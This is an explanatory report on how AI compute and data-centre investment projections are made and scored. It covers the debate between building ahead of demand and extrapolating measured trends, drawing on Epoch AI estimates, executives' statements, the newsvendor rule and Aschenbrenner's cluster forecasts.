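# How accurate compute and data-centre investment projections are

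## What compute projections claim and how they are measured

A compute projection predicts how much computing power AI companies will have at a future date, what it will cost, and what AI systems will be able to do with it. In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and also the chips that supply it. Companies publish projections of what they plan to build, and research groups publish projections of what they expect to be built. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Many of the figures below come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI models, chips and data centres.

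### From money to revenue

Almost every projection is based on the same chain of steps. Money buys sites, electrical power and chips. The chips perform arithmetic, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication). FLOP and better algorithms together produce more capable models, which earn revenue that may or may not cover the initial spending.

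The early links are close to plain multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in the cost of training leading models at 3.5 times a year, and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. Multiply the two and compute should grow about 5.2 times a year. The measured growth for leading language models is 5 times. (The agreement is partly luck, since the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020.)

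A correct projection of a company's compute spending can still lead to a wrong estimate of the compute used to train its next flagship model. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. This can happen because the final run is a small part of research compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

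World chip sales are a poor guide to training compute for a similar reason. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. They rent much of this from hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so the firm that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it.

Forecasters link FLOP to capability through scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's error to the compute used to train it. Because algorithms also improve, forecasters often compare training runs from different years using "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. No comparable curve links capability to revenue, which depends on what customers will pay and what competitors charge.

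### Watts and chips

Companies describe data centres by electrical power. This can mean IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts between the two using a peak power usage effectiveness (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most others. Across the 99 sites in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Both figures are capacities; average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

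The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power but about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out some of the IT equipment. All three figures describe roughly the same building, so the difference between $44 billion and $38 billion reflects a change of definition, not a fall in costs.

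Analysts compare different chips using the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI defines it by the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise, its peak speed is half that.

The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt depends on which chips a site uses. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. The Abilene site in Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, has only 824 MW but 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, because it houses different chips. H100-equivalents also don't fully measure chips' capacity for the work they do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for inference (running finished models for users) grew 4.6 times for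 agentic work, where a model carries out tasks over many steps.

A headline about "AI compute growth" could refer to the total stock of installed compute or to the flow of new chip sales. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's installed stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The compute in chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two growth rates therefore differ in both what they measure and the period they cover.

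### Stages of a project, and periods of spending

Announced capacity is power a company has said it will build, whether or not it has the money, permits or contracts. Commitment is the next stage and is usually given as committed spending, the amount a company must pay under contract, sometimes with conditions or exit clauses. Operating capacity is switched on and available to run chips.

Capacity figures differ widely depending on whether they count proposed, expected or operating power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted 181 GW of planned power in 2025 proposals for sites above 100 MW, about twice the 2024 figure. Uptime, which certifies data centres, expects half of such proposals to be built and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so it counts on a quarter of the planned power. This is a severe discount, since it seems to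 give no credit for sites that open smaller than planned. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has begun and completion looks likely. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives New Carlisle 1,037 MW today and 1,925 MW in 2028. Both figures describe the site fairly, so a reader needs to know which one a headline uses.

Spending figures need to state the period they cover. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which Epoch AI also expresses as close to $40 billion "on an annualized basis". The annualized figure is the quarter's spending multiplied by four, and Anthropic had not spent $40 billion in any year. Multi-year totals can also mislead, because they don't show how much is spent each year. A plan for $400 billion over five years averages $80 billion a year, but spending in the first year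 may be much lower if most of the building comes late. Such a total is not comparable with another company's capital spending (its outlay on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) for a single year.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

Take a site with one million H100-equivalents, close to Abilene today. Suppose each does 10^15 operations a second, about the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and that the run achieves 40% of that peak. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. Then:

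10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch AI's records, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The imagined site would supply that much compute in 27 days and 3.7 times as much in its hundred days. Larger runs may exist, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading ones.

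Each assumption in the sum is open to dispute, and the answer moves a good deal with them.

| Assumption changed | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10^27 | 3.7 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 6.8 × 10^27 | 7.3 |
| 15% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.4 |
| Half the site | 1.7 × 10^27 | 1.8 |

Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which supports the higher figure. But 40% utilisation looks high, and a lower rate would reduce the estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and less for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

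The last row is probably the most important in practice, because companies need their chips for customers and experiments as well as for the next model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI called the idea of using about half of OpenAI's chips for a three-month run "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Those chips are newer and each is more powerful than an H100, but the run still used far less than OpenAI's total computing capacity.

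News reports often confuse the cost of a site with the cost of a training run. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a site like Abilene costs about $31 billion. The hundred-day run in the same example uses 2.4 billion chip-hours, and it costs $3.6–7.2 billion at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. Training-run cost includes only the share of hardware and energy (and in some estimates staff) attributed to one run, and the site is used for other work for years afterwards.

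### Forecasts, targets, promises and scenarios

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, and it is judged by how far it is from the outcome. Forecasts with probability ranges can also be judged by how often outcomes fall inside such ranges. Some forecasts are so imprecise that they can only be marked right or wrong. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's "GPT-6" would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, which came true, but it did not specify how much more, so the distance between forecast and outcome cannot be measured.

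A target is what a company is trying to reach. In 2025, xAI projected that its Colossus 2 site in Memphis would reach a gigawatt in 12 months, while the sites Epoch AI tracked ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Managers may set an aggressive date to hurry contractors, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a missed forecast. It is, however, good evidence of how far to discount the next target.

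A promise commits a party to deliver or pay, so the test is whether that party did so. The exit clauses matter as much as the headline sum. A company can keep every promise it made and still provide less capacity than the public thought it had promised.

A scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held. Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass given compute thresholds by 2030 includes a median, a "conservative" case and an "aggressive" case. The median is a forecast and can be scored against the outcome. Each of the other two is wrong only if its inputs would not have produced its outputs, though if the pair is meant to span the plausible range, it fails when the outcome falls outside that range. A single condition can separate a scenario from a forecast. In November 2025 Epoch AI wrote that, if trends held, the largest training run in two years could use around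 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The condition makes this a scenario, but people who repeat the number tend to leave it out.

### Scoring the error

A percentage is an adequate measure of error in a cost projection. A site budgeted at $30 billion that ends up costing $36 billion has overrun by 20%, provided both figures cover the same items and the same amount of power.

Schedule errors should be measured in months to a stated threshold, such as full operation, because large sites open in stages and "open" can mean one building of many. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027. By November 2026 it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. The forecast date has slipped by seven to nine months so far, and the final delay is not yet known.

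Percentage errors work poorly for quantities that grow by multiples. A forecast of training compute can be 900% too high but never more than 100% too low, so averaging percentage errors penalises overestimates more than underestimates. Scoring forecasts by log10(forecast/outcome) corrects this. A score of 0 is perfect, +1 means the forecast was ten times too high, and −1 means it was ten times too low. The unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so half a unit is a factor of about 3.2.

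A 2024 backward test by Epoch AI illustrates the measure. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25, so the score is −0.30. Growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25 and a score of +0.18. These results overstate forecasting accuracy because the growth rates come from data that include the models being tested. A forecaster in 2020 could have chosen rates from 3 to 7 times a year, which give scores from about −0.5 to +0.5.

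An error of this type can also be expressed as time. Training compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude) is off by about five months.

The outcomes are uncertain, which limits how precisely anyone can score a projection. The records behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* have 90% ranges of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. An apparent miss of 0.3 on a model with a "likely" estimate could therefore be due entirely to error in that estimate. Power estimates for data centres are much tighter, within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time.

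People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about how far to trust the projections, and they fall broadly into three groups. The first holds that companies should build ahead of demand, because sites take years to build and a shortage costs more than a surplus. The second trusts measured trends and extends them until a specific bottleneck gives reason to stop. The third starts from earlier build-outs, such as railways and telecoms, and expects delays, overruns and excess capacity. The groups disagree about whether demand will arrive in time to pay for construction, how long a growth rate can continue after the conditions that produced it have ended, and which past projects, if any, resemble the current build-out.

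## The case for building ahead of demand

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the big cloud companies might have overbuilt by the following year. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet and Google, replied that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here". Alphabet's capital spending rose from $13 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In October 2026 the company's president, Ruth Porat, still called it "capacity constrained" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). By Alphabet's own account, the surplus Sandler asked about has not appeared.

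Other builders make the same comparison. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that the risk of building too slowly was higher (Fortune, 2025). That November, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much" (quoted by the technology site CIOL).

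Supporters of building ahead of demand argue that demand already exceeds supply, and that sites take years to build, so a company has to order before it knows what it will need. They also argue that spare capacity has other uses and that a company that falls behind may never catch up.

### Demand exceeds supply

Builders have an interest in reporting a shortage, so their actions are better evidence of one than their statements. Microsoft has been rationing chips, supplying its own assistant, Copilot, before customers of its Azure cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*. Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that outside companies have offered to buy Meta's computing capacity at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". He gave no figure for the premium, and an offer may not lead to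 a sale, but a price from a buyer is still stronger evidence than an executive's description of demand.

All of this concerns 2026, but a site started now will serve customers in 2028 or later. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said on the same call that usage was "harder to predict" over that longer period.

Prices could also fall while demand stays strong. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, argues that cheap Chinese open-source models will turn language models into a commodity, and that the most likely long-term result is massive capital destruction in the US. When Shontell (2026) put this to Porat in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, Porat called it "illogical" to say that a company short of capacity can't earn a return on it. But a company can sell all its capacity for less than it cost, so the claim isn't illogical. Google Cloud's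 operating profit is better evidence against Wood's argument. It more than tripled in a year, to $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, though this doesn't show what prices will be when the new sites open.

### Sites take years to build

In October 2026, Porat said of investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late". A large site can take more than three years to reach a gigawatt, so a company that waits for firm orders may have to turn customers away in the meantime.

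The long wait applies mostly to land, power and buildings. Meta is trying to get as much capacity as it can for 2026 and 2027, but for 2028 onwards it is laying down buildings and networks and leaving the decision on servers until later. Servers are where most of the money goes. Of the $41 billion that Microsoft spent on capital projects between April and June 2026, two-thirds went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, presented this mix as protection against overbuilding, since the company can slow its chip purchases if demand weakens. (Her answer appears in a Chinese-language summary of the July call, StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026).)

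Hood's point means that the early commitment is smaller than the headline totals. It also weakens part of Pichai's 2024 argument that surplus infrastructure would do little harm because it has "long useful lives". Buildings do, but the processors inside them have much shorter ones.

### Spare capacity has other uses

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg explained what the company could do with surplus compute. AI research would get the new compute first. Meta would use what was left to improve recommendations and advertising, which he described as "compute-starved", and could then rent capacity to the outside companies that were asking for it almost every week. In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would then slow construction and take "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into the capacity it had.

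On Epoch AI's trend, chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year, so after two years the same computing power costs about 45% of the original price. A company that buys its chips two years early therefore loses roughly 55% of what it paid for them, before interest and upkeep. Meta could survive such a loss, since even $200 billion is only about ten months of its revenue at the second-quarter 2026 rate.

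The offers Meta had received by July 2026 confirm that it could rent out capacity, but they came during a shortage, when Meta had no surplus. If its forecasts prove too high, other companies' forecasts probably will too, and they will all be looking for tenants at once. Research is a more dependable use for spare capacity because Meta doesn't need to find tenants, but research doesn't directly generate revenue to cover the cost of the chips.

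### A company that falls behind may not catch up

In September 2025, Zuckerberg worried that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be possible within three years, and that a company that had built too slowly would miss it. OpenAI has made a more commercial version of the argument to investors. In a memo excerpted in the newsletter taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" and described its lead over Anthropic as "widening".

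The memo's figures don't show a lead that is hard to close. They put OpenAI at 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, and Anthropic, by OpenAI's estimate, at 1.4 GW in 2025. At OpenAI's growth rate, that left Anthropic about three months behind. Because both companies are growing, the gap in gigawatts can widen while the delay stays the same. Li also told investors in July 2026 that Meta's AI products should be valuable whether or not its models are at the frontier, although being there would open new markets. Of the four premises, this one has the weakest evidence, yet it adds the most to the apparent cost of a shortage.

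### How far ahead to build

If a shortage costs more than a surplus, a company should build more than it expects to need. The newsvendor rule, a standard result in operations research, gives how much more. In the rule's standard example, a newsagent has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. The newsagent loses a sale for each paper they are short and wastes each paper left over.

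For a data-centre builder, let cu be the loss per unit of missing capacity and co the loss per unit of idle capacity. One more unit of capacity saves cu if customers turn out to need it and costs co if they don't. The company should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

cu × P(demand > capacity) = co × P(demand ≤ capacity)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this becomes:

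P(demand ≤ capacity) = cu / (cu + co)

With cu = 3 and co = 1, the right-hand side is 0.75, so the company builds to the 75th percentile of its demand forecast.

Suppose the company's median forecast is 10 GW, and it sees about a two-in-three chance that demand will fall within a factor of two of that, between 5 and 20 GW. The 75th percentile is then 16 GW. The table also gives the answer for a spread of a factor of three. The calculations assume a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

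| cu : co | Build to percentile | Spread of a factor of 2 | Spread of a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25th | 6.3 GW | 4.8 GW |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 3 : 1 | 75th | 16 GW | 21 GW |
| 9 : 1 | 90th | 24 GW | 41 GW |

A company that follows the rule at a cost ratio of 3 to 1 will have idle capacity three times out of four, so a later surplus would not by itself prove the plan was foolish. The rule also implies that, as long as a shortage costs more than a surplus, a company should order more capacity when it knows less about future demand.

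### Problems with the inputs

AI companies have only a few years of very fast growth on which to base their forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that if a company buys compute for tenfold annual revenue growth, and the growth comes a year late or is only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A year's delay would leave demand at a tenth of the plan. Fivefold growth would leave it at half the plan after one year and a quarter after two.

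The risk of bankruptcy also undermines the rule's assumption that every idle unit costs the same. For a company that depends on investors' money, the loss from the unit that makes it insolvent is the whole company. Meta and Anthropic could therefore have identical forecasts and both be right to build very different amounts.

Builders answer that their forecasts have so far been too low. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta kept building to what it thought was "an aggressive assumption" and kept finding that it wanted more capacity. That is good evidence that Meta's past forecasts were too low, but it comes from a single boom. Meta's plan to choose servers late is a stronger answer, because the company then has to forecast its most expensive purchases over a shorter period.

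The costs of shortage and surplus are harder to defend, because the company that wants to build also estimates them. If the surplus cost, co, is the 55% loss on chips bought two years early, then for the shortage cost, cu, to be three times as large, each missing chip must lose the company about 1.7 times its price in profit. Renting out capacity is unlikely to earn that much. If the premium that Meta's would-be buyers offered were 30%, the rule would give 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.55), or the 35th percentile, which is less than the company expects to need.

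The case for building above the median therefore depends on larger gains. Zuckerberg expects them. He said in July 2026 that selling "intelligence" will bring a much higher margin than selling compute. He may be right, but outsiders can't check his estimate, and they have even less evidence for judging the gain from reaching superintelligence first. If the company believes the ratio is 3 to 1 when it is actually 1 to 1, it builds 16 GW in the example instead of the right amount, 10 GW. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the extra 6 GW costs about $230 billion.

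A company will also build too much if someone else bears part of the loss. Shontell reported that, by some estimates, private lenders have more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, often smaller operators and special-purpose vehicles. If others bear half of co, the builder's target in the example rises from the 75th to the 86th percentile, or from 16 to 21 GW. The interest that lenders charge makes the builder pay for the possible loss in advance, but only if they have judged the risk correctly. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI wanted no government bailout and that the market should let failing companies fail, which would spare taxpayers but not creditors.

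### Counting the same customers

The newsvendor rule was made for one seller. Suppose a customer needs 3 GW and will choose one of three equally good suppliers, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning. With cu = 3 and co = 1, every gigawatt a supplier builds has an expected gain of 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3, so each supplier builds all 3 GW. None of them has made an error, but 6 of the 9 GW will have no customer.

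Pichai limited his 2024 claim to "for us here", and it could be true of each company separately even if the industry as a whole builds too much. Analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend a combined total of over $720 billion on capital projects in 2026. There are signs that their demand forecasts overlap, though the extent is not public. Meta buys capacity from other companies while others bid for its own, and when an analyst asked why in July 2026, Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". A business that asks three suppliers for the same capacity looks like unmet demand to all three. Reports of a shortage from several companies are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the companies had separate customers.

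Builders can reply that compute is easy to reassign, so a supplier that loses a contract can rent its chips to the supplier that wins it. This helps when the wrong supplier has the capacity, but not when total capacity exceeds demand, as with the 9 GW built for a customer who needs 3 GW.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI expects the market to be so large that the overlap won't matter. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he said that perhaps 10 or 20 million people use AI agents, compared with roughly a billion who use ChatGPT, and that the world will not have enough compute for all of them. The use of agents could therefore grow 50 to 100 times without ChatGPT gaining any users. However, most of that billion would have to want an agent, and someone would have to pay the running costs. The three sites in the example need far less growth, since they would fill if demand tripled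 before their chips were out of date.

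## The case for extrapolating measured trends

Outsiders can measure how fast training runs have grown, but they can't check a company's estimate of what a compute shortage would cost it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Some forecasters therefore assume this growth will continue, and then look for anything that could stop it, such as a shortage of power, chips, data or money.

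Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*) and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner all extrapolate measured trends, but their conclusions differ widely. Aschenbrenner projects that the largest training cluster in 2030 will draw about 100 GW, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects 9 GW, with 2 million chips costing $200 billion.

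### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner divides AI progress into three sources. Two of them are raw compute, which grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, and better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute and add about another 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. He bases the rate for algorithms on image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and on a similar but less certain estimate for language models.

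The third source is "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include letting it work through a problem step by step and giving it tools such as a web browser. Aschenbrenner gives no yearly rate for it. He finds unhobbling hard to put on the same scale, and judges only that its gains are at least roughly similar in size to those from the other two sources.

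Orders of magnitude are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the growth factors. Over three years, his two rates give 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3 orders of magnitude, a thousandfold rise in effective compute. The table's last column adds unhobbling at the same rate as the others, only as an illustration.

| Yearly rate for each source | Compute and algorithms, 3 years | With unhobbling, 3 years |
|---|---|---|
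| 0.4 | 2.4 (250 times) | 3.6 (4,000 times) |
| 0.5 | 3.0 (1,000 times) | 4.5 (32,000 times) |
| 0.6 | 3.6 (4,000 times) | 5.4 (250,000 times) |

Raising or lowering a single rate by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year doubles or halves the three-year result, and nobody knows the rates that precisely. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 6 a year since 2020 (90% range), which is 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 is below that range.

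His best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 was about 5 orders of magnitude, with a range of 3 to 6. At his own rates, four years would add only 4 orders of magnitude. Reaching 5 requires either a cluster ten times larger than the trend implies, which he called plausible, or counting from an earlier date, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022.

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later essay in the series, projects cluster size by starting from about 10,000 H100-equivalents for GPT-4 and multiplying by ten every two years. That gives 100,000 in 2024, a million in 2026 (about the size of the Abilene data centre today), 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost more than $1 trillion and use over 20% of current US electricity production.

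Most of the gap between Aschenbrenner's 100 GW and the 9 GW in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* arises because he applies the growth rate of training compute to the size of the cluster. Training compute also grew because runs became longer. Epoch AI reports that leading clusters grew by a factor of only about 2.3 a year. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would become about 8 million after eight years, and at his allowance of one kilowatt each they would draw 8 GW. More recent growth is closer to his assumption, however. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year.

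### From world supply to one company

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, starts from the supply of chips. He expects chip efficiency to improve 1.35 times a year and production to grow 1.65 times, so the world's AI compute grows about 2.25 times a year. He then expects the leading company's share of that compute to grow 1.5 times a year:

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year for the leader

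Over three years this compounds to 39 times, in line with his forecast of a roughly 40-fold increase by December 2027.

Dean bases the production figure on two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. He expects raw capacity for each to double every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. In his forecast, silicon wafers do not limit production before 2028, because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, and would use no more than about 40% by 2027 even if output doubled yearly. After that, he expects wafer supply to slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year.

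The leader's rising share can add to its growth only temporarily. Dean projects that the share will rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. If it kept growing 1.5 times a year, it would reach 100% four years later, so the leader's growth must slow towards the world's well before then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic and OpenAI may increase their shares quickly for a few years, but that continued scaling after that "would require an economic transformation".

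A single training run faces the same limit. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way, and expected the installed stock to grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if runs don't get longer, the largest run would need 40% of the stock after five years if training compute grows 4-fold a year, and 120% if it grows 5-fold. If the stock instead keeps growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, those shares fall to about 7% and 20%.

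Dean regards his sections on chip supply and its distribution as informed forecasts that don't depend on the *AI 2027* story. His figures for training runs depend much more on the story's rapid progress. The fictional model Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027 on about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, for a total of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's 2024 trend, which grows fourfold a year from 5 × 10^25, gives about 2 × 10^27 for the same date. Dean's figure is ten times higher because he assumes the leading company devotes over a third of its compute to the run for most of a year.

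### Epoch AI's four bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. Six years at that rate would take the largest run from 5 × 10^25 to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and latency (the delays as signals pass between chips) would each allow.

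Power was the constraint most likely to bind first. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, needed 27 MW, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 GW

On the supply side, 15% annual growth would take US data centres from 40 GW to about 90 GW. Other uses would need 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have 33% of the AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one run:

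30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

That is enough for the 6 GW run. But the 80% looks too high, because Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only a small part of research compute spending, though their figures cover a whole year and a company can concentrate its chips during a run. At 20%, the supply falls to 2 GW, which supports about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. This is a third of the original figure, but when compute grows 4 times a year, the difference is only about ten months of growth. With growth this fast, even a large error in an input moves the forecast date by less than a year.

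Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 30 times the largest known training set. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a developer with 30 times more data should also make the model 30 times larger. Compute can then rise 900-fold, to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, and images and video would allow more. Latency also limits compute, because a model trains on batches of data one after another and only so many batches fit into a run of a given length.

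| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. The low ends of the power, chip and data ranges all fall below that figure, so a low outcome for any one of the three would prevent it.

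### From feasible to likely

The 2024 analysis did not assess whether companies would be willing to invest in the training runs it found feasible. In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI judged that present trends would most likely continue, with investment as the main uncertainty. It estimated that the largest run in 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, half the figure in the 2024 analysis, though both are round numbers.

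Epoch AI based the stronger claim partly on spending plans that already covered the next generation of clusters, up to 2028, and on AI companies' revenue, which was growing by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection. This is good evidence for the forecast through 2027 and 2028, but the forecast for 2029 and 2030 is based mostly on the trend itself.

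The largest training run could grow more slowly than the measured trend and still reach 10^29 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. From GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, it would have to grow by a factor of about 3 a year to reach the lower figure, or 3.5 to reach the higher one.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Epoch AI itself raised the main objection to long extrapolations. In a projection starting in 2022, it argued that spending on compute can't grow much faster than the economy for many years, so the fast trend in training compute must eventually end. It called its results "projections, not predictions" because they show only what past trends imply if extended. It gave 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast trend could last about 8 more years, 20% to one of 12 years and 5% to one of 18. Growth would then slow towards Moore's law, the historical pace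 of chip improvement, with compute doubling roughly every 20 months. The median projection for 2030 was about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, only a factor of two to four below Epoch AI's later figures.

This growth cannot continue far beyond 2030. Epoch AI describes a $200 billion cluster as close to 1% of US GDP. If the cost of the largest cluster then grew 2.5 times a year, it would equal all of today's US GDP about five years later. Aschenbrenner's rough projection reaches extreme figures sooner, with world AI investment at $8 trillion a year around 2030, more than a quarter of US GDP when he wrote, and AI using as much electricity as the US produced at that time.

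Aschenbrenner accepts that the trend will end. He thinks a trillion-dollar cluster is about the most that anyone could afford, and expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown earlier, with training compute growing 3 to 4 times more slowly after 2027–2029. The dispute is therefore about when growth will slow. The prospect of a slowdown is a weak objection to a forecast for 2028, because much of that year's spending is already planned, but a nearly decisive one to extending the same growth rate to 2035.

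### Whether the growth rates are independent

Adding growth rates is valid even when they influence each other, as long as each estimate already allows for that influence. The total can be wrong if a forecaster changes one rate and leaves the others alone. Epoch AI cites some evidence that researchers need more compute to find better algorithms. If so, a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and a projection that missed the slowdown would overestimate both, so the errors would add up.

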